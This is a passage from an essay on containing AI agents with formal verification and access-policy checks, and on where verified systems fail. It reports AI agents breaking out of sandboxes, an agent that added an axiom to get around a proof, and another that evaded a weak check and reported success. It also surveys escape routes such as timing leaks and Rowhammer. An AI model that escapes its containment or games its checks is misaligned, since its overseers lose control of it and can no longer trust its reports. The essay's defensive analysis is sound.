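She wants agents to download packages and has blocked them from deleting any, but she intends them only to read. The solver therefore looks for an action that begins with `package:` but is neither `package:Delete` nor `package:Read`. It returns `package:Write`, the permission agents need to leave notes for each other. If she replaces the star in `package:*` with `Read`, the solver finds no such action. That result covers every possible action name, including any the vendor has not yet added.

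The tool can't work out that writing is dangerous here, so somebody has to state the limit. An engineer who thinks of the store as a source of packages may not realize that agents could use it to communicate. Some limits are common enough that AWS checks them for everyone, such as whether a storage area is open to the public. "No agent may write anything that another agent can read" could similarly become a standard check for AI companies. Artifactory has its own permission system, so OpenAI would first have needed those rules translated into logic.

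Cedar, another AWS project, is a language for writing such rules. A program sends each request to Cedar's evaluator, which refuses it unless a rule permits it. A single matching `forbid` outweighs any number of `permit` rules. Two lines could have governed the agent that contacted the Philadelphia police:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"open", resource);
forbid (principal, action == Action::"submitForm", resource);
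```

The first line lets the agent open any page. The second stops it from submitting forms, even if a colleague later adds a rule that permits every action on some group of sites. Until then, the second line is redundant, because no rule permits submitting forms.

AWS has used the proof assistant Lean to prove that a model of Cedar's evaluator applies the rules this way, including the priority of `forbid`. Customers run a separate evaluator written in Rust, which AWS tests by comparing its answers with the model's on large numbers of random inputs. The evidence about the Rust code therefore comes from testing, though the model gives those tests an unusually reliable standard.

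Cedar checks only the requests that reach it, so it too depends on Moon and Varshney's effect exclusivity. An agent that can run Python could send the form with a few lines of code unless a sandbox prevents it. The rule also can't distinguish a false tip from an honest one, so it has to forbid both.

For Anthropic's incidents, the relevant settings were those of the network. AWS offers a tool for checking these too, the VPC Reachability Analyzer, which uses a customer's routing tables and firewall rules to work out whether traffic can get from one point to another. Irregular's test machines had a path to an address outside the exercise, and such an analysis would have found it before Claude did, provided the tool could read all the settings involved.

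In OpenAI's case, this kind of analysis would have found only one path from the sandbox to the internet, an indirect one through Artifactory. OpenAI had intended that path, so it would not have counted as an error. The analysis would still have shown that the only barrier between the agents and the internet was a single Java service that they all shared.

Settings also change much more often than kernels. OpenAI points out that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap, and it plans to have its own agents continuously attack its research environment to find such gaps. A solver could check the policies after every change, usually within seconds. It would catch a new rule that reopened an old route, while the attacking agents might find something like Artifactory's faulty signature check, which does not appear in any policy.

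## Flaws found in systems that had been proved correct

A solver that checks access rules cannot find a fault in the program that enforces them, and every proof about a program also leaves something out. To find out how much this matters, researchers have attacked verified software as they would any other software. They found many faults, nearly all in parts that no proof covered.

### Three searches for faults

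*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs over more than eight months by reading the code and specifications and by running the systems while a fuzzer duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes.

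Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested 11 compilers with random C programs. Each program had only one correct output, so if two compilers gave different results, at least one was wrong. They found more than 325 bugs in three years. One version of GCC, for example, compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 so that 1 came out larger. Every compiler silently mistranslated at least one valid program, including CompCert, whose developer had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning.

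*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a more recent test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in the proof assistant Lean. In April 2026, a Claude agent ran 16 fuzzers on the library for about 19 hours, completing 105 million runs in total. The tester had first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up on code it knew was verified.

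| Where the faults were | Three distributed systems | CompCert | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model of the processor | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code around the proof | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Violations of a proved property | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are impressive. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols that keep the servers' copies consistent, which are notoriously hard to program, and found none. A one-year sample of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 such mistakes. Yang and colleagues spent six processor-years testing CompCert without finding an error in its verified optimisation stages, though every other compiler they tested had errors in the equivalent stages. The counts in the other rows are less reliable because they depend on where the testers looked. For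 example, Fonseca and colleagues did not search the operating system or the hardware.

### The code next to the proof

Most of the faults were in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk or its users. In Verdi, this code used line breaks to separate a client's commands but did not check for line breaks inside the client's data. A client could therefore hide a second command in the data of the first, and the verified part would carry out both correctly. A verified hypervisor would have the same problem if the parser that handles its incoming requests were faulty.

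Another of Verdi's faults is harder to classify. One function, generated from verified Coq code, builds a list by calling itself once for each entry. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server that was updating it. Fonseca and colleagues count this as an interface fault because the memory limit is part of the surrounding system. A user could fairly call it a fault in verified code, since the proof did not account for the limit.

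CompCert's six faults in this category were in its front end, which reads the C source. For example, CompCert treated `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, but the comparison should always be true because the right-hand side is always 0 or 1.

In lean-zip, no theorem covered the code that reads archive files. That code used a length stated in the file without checking it, and could request more memory than the machine had. The same false length exposed a more serious fault in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program runs on. The runtime added 24 bytes to the requested size of an array, and for sizes near the 64-bit maximum the sum wrapped round to a tiny number. The program then read a large amount of data into a tiny block of memory. Lean's developers fixed this on 14 April and added overflow checks to similar calculations, according to the release notes of Lean (2026).

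The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, probably in large part because of Lean's built-in memory safety. The library's main theorem does not fully explain the result. It states that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, so it covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker could supply a file made some other way.

Developers can respond to such flaws by extending the proof or by testing the code around it. CompCert's developer extended the proof to much of the front end. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that run only on the unverified parts, often just a few hundred lines, and detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

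### When the specification is wrong

A network sometimes delivers the same request twice. IronFleet discards the duplicate, so a client who asks a counter to add one does not end up adding two, but its specification did not require this. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that the application could remove duplicates itself. Even so, a customer could easily have relied on this unproved property.

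The other specification fault was in a sample photo-sharing program for Chapar. After finding a post marked "Uploaded", the program should have checked that the photo existed. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, which it had just established, so the check could never fail, as with COBALT's empty query.

A wrong specification is especially dangerous for a sandbox because the code is consistent with the proof. Nothing looks wrong until an agent uses the gap or engineers try to prove a stronger property, as Li and colleagues did for SeKVM.

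Engineers can find gaps in a specification by deliberately adding a bug to the program and checking whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet. Their tool needed an average of 18 to 8,015 random attempts, depending on the function, to disable the duplicate check without breaking the proof. In a hypervisor, an engineer could remove the line that clears a buffer between guests. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not protect the first guest's data.

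Another way to check a specification is to prove what follows from it and look for absurd results. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could change the counter to any value. They recommend having such checks designed by people who did not write the specification. The seL4 Foundation runs ordinary tests on verified code, partly to confirm that the specification describes what the developers intended.

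### Compilers and the meaning of C

The two CompCert faults in the processor model concerned a PowerPC instruction that can hold only a 16-bit number. The model did not limit the number's size, so CompCert could produce an instruction that was correct according to the model but does not exist. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected it.

Yang and colleagues also describe a case from Google's Native Client. A routine change to its C code introduced the expression `1 << 32` on a machine with 32-bit integers. C does not define the result, and the compiler turned one of the sandbox's safety checks into an instruction that did nothing. The compiler had no bug, and a verified compiler could have done the same, because its guarantee applies only to programs whose behaviour C defines.

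Proofs that reach the machine code, such as those for xv6 and the standard 32-bit Arm build of seL4, deal with both problems. If a compiler deleted a necessary check, for example, the proof would fail. These proofs still depend on a model of the processor, which can itself be wrong, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in theirs.

### Errors in the tools that check proofs

IronFleet's package contained a 64-bit copy of the solver Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed when it started. The tool that ran the verification stopped reading the output at a line that said there were no errors, so it missed the report of the crash on the next line. As a result, it could report any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. A simple precaution is to regularly give the tools a false claim and confirm that they reject it.

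Those faults were accidents, but someone who writes a proof may also try to deceive the checker. Lean checks every proof step with a small core. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw in this core that Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the core could use the flaw to make it accept any false theorem. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways, and the flaw did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs.

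Six days later, Lean's developers fixed another flaw, and this one defeated comparator too. Ramana Kumar had used the flaw to publish a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. Lean accepted the proof and reported that it rested on no unproved assumptions.

Kumar's fake proof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker. According to Lean's release notes, nanoda did not have the flaw in Lean's kernel, but the same proof also exploited a different bug in nanoda. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, concludes that independent rechecking was not enough against the kernel flaw. A second checker is still useful, however, because a cheat has to find a flaw in each. Lean's developers plan to invest in more checkers.

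An engineer is very unlikely to trigger these flaws by accident, but they matter more for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to use proofs from an untrusted AI. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted by Brossard). An AI company that accepts proofs from its models should run several checkers, each isolated from the program that produced the proof.

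### Professional attackers against seL4

The best-known attack on a verified system was on a helicopter. In 2013, professional attackers hired by the US defence research agency DARPA gained enough control of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird to crash it or send it anywhere they chose, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Boeing's engineers then moved the software of the helicopter's mission computer, which handles communication and planning, onto seL4. They put the camera software in a virtual machine running Linux and the critical software outside it.

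*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the rematch. The attackers had six weeks, all the source code and full knowledge of the design, but could not break in remotely. DARPA's team also gave them root access inside the camera's virtual machine, which let them run any code there, but they could not get out or disrupt the helicopter's operation. In a similar test on a small quadcopter in flight, they destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working.

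In February 2017, the helicopter flew under attack from rogue camera software and an infected USB stick, with a safety pilot on board. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

The test is directly relevant to containment because an AI agent that took over its guest kernel would also have root access inside its virtual machine. The test also gave the attackers more help than most real attackers get. But they had only six weeks, which is little compared with the three million GPU hours that JFrog reports for the OpenAI incident. The camera's virtual machine also needed only a narrow connection to the rest of the helicopter, and the software at the other end checked the data it received. An agent that downloads packages and communicates with outside services needs many more connections.

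DARPA's *HACMS* overstates the result when it describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. At the time, the proofs for Arm builds of seL4 that run virtual machines covered functional correctness but not yet integrity or confidentiality. The programme also assumed correct hardware and excluded physical attacks. The attackers' failure in this test is therefore good evidence that the whole design was secure, but not proof.

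### Leaks through timing

A program can learn another's secrets without reading its memory. Suppose an agent and a hospital database take turns on one processor and share its *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The agent fills the cache with its own data. The database then looks up a patient and reads one table if the patient's test was positive and another if it was negative. Each table pushes out some of the agent's data, but from a different part of the cache.

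When the agent next runs, it times its own reads. Most take a few nanoseconds, but those that go to main memory take perhaps a hundred. The positions of the slow reads reveal which table the database used, and therefore the test result.

A confidentiality proof can hold even while an agent learns a patient's result from how long its reads take. In seL4's model, each read returns the same value whatever the patient's result, and the model does not include how long the read takes.

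*Speculative execution* creates further leaks. When the repaired network card checks whether `len` is above 4,096, the processor may predict the result and continue before it has the value. If the prediction is wrong, the processor can briefly read a secret beyond the end of the buffer and use that secret to choose another address to read. It then cancels the work, leaving the registers and memory exactly as the proof predicts. But the second read has changed the cache, and the guest may be able to measure the change.

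Verifying the processor would not necessarily rule out Spectre flaws. A chip maker could prove that a circuit follows the instruction set manual, but the manual usually doesn't specify timing, so a chip with Spectre flaws can comply with it fully. The proof would need a stricter description of the hardware that also limits what timing can reveal.

The seL4 developers' answer is *time protection*. The kernel gives each domain its own part of the shared cache. When it switches domains, it clears the smaller caches and the branch predictors, which the processor uses for its guesses. It also makes each switch take a fixed time, so that the time spent clearing reveals nothing. Researchers have built prototypes, but the proof whose obstacles Sison describes is unfinished. The method also requires the kernel to clear all the relevant state, which many processors do not allow. Until then, an AI company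 can avoid sharing hardware by running agents on different physical machines from any data they must not learn.

### Memory that changes without a write

Proofs about kernels normally assume that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. Main memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in cells arranged in rows. If a program reads the same rows often enough, charge can leak from cells in neighbouring rows and flip their bits. In the *Rowhammer* attack, a program does this to change memory it has no permission to write.

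In 2015, researchers at Google used Rowhammer to gain control of a Linux machine by altering the tables that map a program to its memory. They also used it to escape from the Native Client sandbox. Native Client's checker had approved the code before it ran, but Rowhammer flipped bits in the code and turned safe instructions into unsafe ones. The verified checker RockSalt would not have prevented this, because its theorem covers only the code as it was when checked.

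A proof about the memory chip's circuit would not help if it assumed that each cell stores data perfectly, because the fault is physical. Protection has to come from the hardware and from testing. Error-correcting memory repairs a single flipped bit in a word and usually detects two, though researchers have produced patterns of flips that get past it. Newer chips are designed to refresh rows under attack, and a hypervisor can leave unused rows between guests. Engineers can also test their own servers with known attack patterns, but undiscovered patterns may still work.

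### Accelerators

AI models run on accelerators, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU has its own memory and internal software, called *firmware*, and a large driver on the host or guest controls it. Like a network card, a GPU accesses the machine's main memory directly. The proofs for seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine do not yet cover the control of devices with this kind of access.

If a hypervisor gives an agent's virtual machine direct control of a GPU, only an IOMMU stops the agent from using the GPU to overwrite the hypervisor. Even a correct IOMMU controls only access to the host's memory, so an agent that finds a flaw in the GPU's firmware may still be able to read data that an earlier user left on the device or leave altered firmware for the next user. Accelerators may also exchange data over direct links that bypass the host's IOMMU.

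Most agents don't need access to a GPU. The model runs on separate servers, and the sandbox that executes the agent's commands often needs only an ordinary processor. Agents that train models or write GPU code, as they do in AI research, do need access. An AI company could give them a service that accepts a limited set of jobs, but that service would itself have to be proved correct or thoroughly tested. If an agent needs full control of a GPU, it is safer to give the agent a whole physical machine and restore the machine's firmware before anyone else uses it.

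### What an attacker has left

In an unverified kernel, any line of code may contain a mistake that lets an agent escape. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can break a proved property only if the programmer makes an error in the code and another error, in the specification or the tools, hides it. An attacker will therefore usually do better to look for a false assumption.

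The seL4 Foundation reports no functional defects in the verified code, and no integrity defects since the integrity proof was finished. But developers have found defects in mature builds without proofs, including those for multicore processors and for virtual machines on x86, which many cloud servers need. The developers reported these results themselves, though the code is public and anyone could publish a counterexample.

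A proof does not guarantee that the remaining attacks are difficult. If a hypervisor has a perfect proof but an engineer misconfigures the IOMMU, the agent can exploit that mistake without finding a flaw in the hypervisor. An agent that can run code on the machine can also test many of the proof's assumptions by timing its reads or hammering its memory.

Defenders can work from the same list of assumptions. The seL4 developers run hundreds of tests on every code change, with fairly dense testing of unverified parts such as cache handling. When a test of an unverified part fails, they know which assumption was false and which theorems depended on it.

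## What proofs cost, and whether AI can write them

Proving a kernel correct takes far more effort than running hundreds of tests on every code change. Li and colleagues, who verified the small core of SeKVM, cite ten person-years of work for seL4's 9,000 lines of code and three for CertiKOS's 6,500. The Linux kernel, including KVM, has more than two million lines.

### What it would take to verify Linux and KVM

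At seL4's rate, a proof for two million lines would take about 2,200 person-years, or 100 people working for 22 years. The other two projects took less work per line.

| System | Lines of code | Person-years of proof | Person-years for two million lines at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 9,000 | 10 | 2,200 |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 3 | 920 |
| KCore, the core of SeKVM | 3,800 | 2 | 1,050 |

Even the starting figures are uncertain. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the seL4 proof at about 20 person-years, a total that probably includes general tools and libraries the seL4 team had to build first.

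In some ways the extrapolation is too low. seL4's designers kept the kernel simple, left device drivers out of it and verified it for a single processor core. Linux includes drivers, runs on many cores and has no complete specification. Its parts also depend on each other, so the work probably grows faster than the number of lines. If a thousand functions can change the same list of processes, engineers have to show that each one preserves every invariant about that list. The nearest attempt at this scale was on Microsoft's Hyper-V. According to Li and colleagues, researchers verified 20% of it but did not prove its overall security properties.

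In other ways it is too high. Later teams can reuse the tools and methods that the first ones invented. More importantly, nobody has to verify all two million lines to get a useful guarantee, since KCore is only about 0.2% of that total. All three figures also date from before AI agents could write proofs.

### Keeping a proof up to date

Proofs are usually much longer than the programs they cover. Zhang and colleagues count 8,700 lines of C in seL4 and roughly 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. KCore needed about 33,000 lines of Coq, or nearly nine for each line of code. Most of the Coq is for proving that the code matches its specification, and only 4,800 lines are for proving noninterference.

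Checking a long proof is fast. Isabelle can check the quarter of a million lines about AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine in half an hour on an ordinary laptop, according to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*. The lasting work comes from changes to the code. Suppose a programmer adds a counter to each page of memory that records how many processes use it. The kernel is then correct only if every counter is right, so each system call that shares or releases a page needs a new proof, even if its code gained only one line. A change that leaves a function's specification alone takes much less work, because only that function's proof can break.

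The seL4 developers have done this work since 2009. Their proof was also about a quarter of a million lines when they announced it, and Amazon Science says it is now much longer. The seL4 Foundation finds ordinary tests useful because when one fails, the developers can fix the code before they spend time on its proof. If nobody updates the proof when the code changes, it stops applying to the code, as happened with Wasmtime's compiler rules.

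The proof for xv6, a small teaching kernel, covers the compiled code, so almost any edit to the C source moves addresses and breaks proofs throughout the project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times during the work, and the typical update changed 2,822 lines of specification and proof. An AI agent made the repairs, which took a median of 35 minutes. The longest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new code added a check that changed a specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human engineers would have been willing to repair the proofs after every recompile.

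### Ways to prove less

Verifying a smaller component saves the most work. The proof for KCore took two person-years, and separating KCore from the rest of KVM took one more. But the company gets no guarantee about the remaining code, including the code that handles the network access an escaped agent would want. Basic hypervisor operations also took 17% to 28% longer on SeKVM than on unmodified KVM, though most real applications ran less than 10% slower than they would without a hypervisor.

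A weaker property also takes less work to prove. überSpark, for instance, verified a hypervisor without proving functional correctness. Other teams restrict the kernel so that a solver can do the whole proof. Hyperkernel, for example, does not allow interrupts during a system call. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that such kernels do not support concurrency, which a cloud server needs.

AWS chose a new design in Rust. Outside `unsafe` code, Rust's compiler guarantees memory safety and prevents two parts of a program from writing to the same data at once. In C, engineers have to prove both properties themselves. But a new program lacks the features and fixes that the old one accumulated over many years, so starting over works best for a small component.

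Automatic translation might avoid the need to rewrite code by hand. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, announced in 2024, aims to turn existing C code into Rust of the kind a skilled programmer would write. How much safety this adds depends on the translation. A literal translation of the faulty network card's code would keep C's raw pointers inside an `unsafe` block, and a guest could still write outside the buffer. A better one would use Rust's bounds-checked arrays, so the program would stop before the bad copy. Engineers would also need evidence that the new program does what the old one did, which is a question of functional correctness.

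### Language models on existing proofs

All these measures reduce how much people have to prove. Language models could reduce the work of writing the proofs, and researchers have often used seL4 to test this because people have already proved its theorems. In these tests, the model receives a theorem and the lemmas before it, and has to find a proof that Isabelle accepts.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on a company's own computers. It proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.6% on a third selection, of which Isabelle's own automatic prover, Sledgehammer, proved 40.3%.

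The system built by He and colleagues searches for a proof one step at a time. A small language model generates 128 candidates for the next step, Isabelle tries each one, and the system repairs some of those that fail. Other tools then look for counterexamples to the resulting goals, because a goal with a counterexample cannot be proved. For one theorem about overflow in signed addition, the model generated 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates, and more than half of the rest led to false goals. Discarding both kinds left roughly a quarter of the steps.

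The system proved most of its theorems within ten minutes, but many of them were easy. It proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. The proofs it could replace contained 36.2% of all the proof lines in the test.

He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save experts 71.1% of their effort. They gave it the opening lines of existing proofs and based the figure on whether it could finish them. No expert took part, and the opening lines often contain the main idea. The estimate also leaves out the work of deciding which theorems to prove, so the real saving would probably be smaller.

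General-purpose models have improved quickly at the same kind of task. In a trial by He and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to write a three-step seL4 proof and referred to lemmas that did not exist. Those models worked mainly from a prompt and Isabelle's error messages, whereas a coding agent can also search the project's files and run the checker as often as needed. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that such agents, with no special training in proofs, outperform specialised systems on lemmas in Rocq.

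The best success rates are for Rust. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems verified with a tool called Verus, including an operating system that was not public when the models were trained. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94% of the tasks, at an average of $13.65 and 15 minutes each, so the whole set cost about $11,600. Models also finished 33 proofs that the human developers of an operating-system project had not yet completed.

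These tasks came with the specifications already written, and often with the helper lemmas that experts had used to divide long proofs into manageable parts. When the researchers removed the lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate on the 460 affected tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and the cost rose to $52 per task. In the hardest project, software that manages containers across many servers, it completed only 41% of such tasks. Models therefore seem better at completing a planned proof than at planning one.

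Results also depend on how closely the verification language matches how the machine works. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether models could write both a program and its proof from a specification. They succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny but only 44.2% in Verus, partly because Verus programs use ordinary machine integers and the proofs must handle overflow. Proofs about C code must handle it too, so the Dafny result is a poor guide to how well models would do on a hypervisor in C.

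Even a 94% success rate leaves 52 of the 849 proofs missing. *Vero* (2026), a test on whole Lean projects, counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification. When the agent also wrote the code, a missing proof may mean the code is wrong.

### A kernel in 102 days

The xv6 project produced a complete proof, starting without specifications or lemmas. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran up to eight sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at a time. They spent less than $3,000 on subscriptions, plus the cost of rented machines. The subscriptions were flat-rate, so their price probably understates the computing cost. The figure also excludes the researchers' own time, which was about 0.6 person-years if both worked on the project throughout.

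The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Many simply asked an agent to finish a particular proof. The long ones told agents which abstraction to use. At first, the agents described every file operation in terms of the bytes on the disk, and their specifications became too long to work with. The researchers then had the agents define files and directories first, which allowed them to finish the proofs. The agents were also poor at planning proofs about concurrent code. Several times an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to discard its work and start again with more precise instructions.

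An agent will write out a tedious proof, so the xv6 proof is very long, at about 240 lines for each line of code. Linux with KVM is about 300 times the size of xv6, so at the same ratio its proof would have 480 million lines. Rocq needs 81 minutes to build and check the xv6 proof on a 24-core machine, so building and checking the Linux proof would take that machine about 17 days. More machines would shorten that time, but they wouldn't help with the planning, which took most of the researchers' attention even for a small kernel.

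In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a similar result for the encryption code in the Signal messaging app. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that DeepMind's agents wrote over six million lines of Lean in four weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the theorems apply to the compiled program for Arm processors, and that agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review. It compares the four weeks with twenty years for seL4, but the seL4 figure should be in person-years. Encryption code is also easier to verify than a kernel in one respect, because it deals far less with interrupts and devices. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired there is "a long distance to go" before the method works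 for all software.

### What people still have to read

Rocq's small core checks every step of the xv6 proof, so nobody has to read its 1.6 million lines. An unreliable or hostile model may fail to prove a statement, but it can't get a false one accepted as a theorem unless the checker has a flaw, like those found in Lean.

A model can still cheat by changing what it has to prove. One xv6 agent got stuck because it had not noticed a bug in the kernel. It edited the kernel's code and added an *axiom*, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, to cover the problem. Rocq can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so engineers can catch added axioms automatically by checking that list on every build. Such checks have to be strict. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), about security software that AI agents wrote and verified in the language SPARK, describes an agent that got round a weak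 check and reported success.

The checker cannot establish that a specification is right, because it has nothing to compare the specification with except the code. The SPARK agents wrote a routine for deriving encryption keys that passed every proof despite containing a transposition error. In another case, the code that encodes data for a quantum-resistant scheme was correct for only one choice of the scheme's parameters.

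The xv6 agents made a worse mistake. They proved that the file system stays consistent when the power fails, but the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover files damaged in a crash. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent to archive the finished projects.

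Most of the specifications in a large proof do not have to be trusted. If an agent specifies that the memory allocator may return a page already in use, the proofs of the functions that call it will fail, because those functions need a free page. Errors can go undetected only in the final theorem and in the model of the machine. For xv6, the final theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines from the official description of RISC-V processors. An expert could read all 4,627 lines, though reading alone may not reveal what is missing.

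DeepMind's researchers therefore tested their specifications as well. Human experts reviewed each one, and then the team put two old bugs back into Signal's code. The agents proved that both faulty versions were insecure, so the specifications were strong enough to exclude those two bugs, though they may allow others.

The model of the machine also needs testing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared theirs with a RISC-V board, an emulator and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies in 77 tests. One discrepancy was that their model of the disk completed requests in the order they arrived, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They had to change the model and then the proofs that depended on it.

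### Spending the money on finding bugs instead

An AI company could instead use the same models and money to look for bugs in Linux and KVM. This needs no specification, works on the C code already in use, and makes the system safer with each fix. Language models are good at it, as the flaws they found in Wasmtime and OpenBSD show. Attackers can use the same models, and Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes several start-ups developing AI verification in response.

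The case for patching is that the flaws should run out. If a kernel has 1,000 exploitable flaws and each month's search finds half of those that remain, only about one is left after ten months. A defender can also search new code before releasing it, while an attacker has to wait until the release.

The result is less encouraging if developers keep changing the kernel. If they introduce 20 new flaws a month and the search still finds half of the total, about 20 will remain after each search, however long the company continues. Some flaws are also harder to find than others. If 100 of the original flaws are so subtle that a month's search has only a 1% chance of finding each one, about 89 of them will remain after a year.

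Having 100 obscure flaws is much better than having 1,000 obvious ones, and an attacker with similar models would struggle to find the obscure ones too. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and may have more computing power or a newer model. Like a clean record in behavioural tests, a search that finds nothing cannot show that no flaws remain. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look on machines that have not installed it. The kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026 was already public.

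Attempting a proof can also reveal bugs, including some that testing would miss. When xv6 loads a new program into memory, the processor's instruction cache may still contain code from the program that used that memory before. xv6 did not clear the cache, so a process could have run another program's old instructions. The developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which, unlike the RISC-V board, did not keep old instructions, so testing there could not have revealed the bug. Someone who knew the processor manual well could have found it by reading the code, but the proof could not be completed until the bug was fixed.
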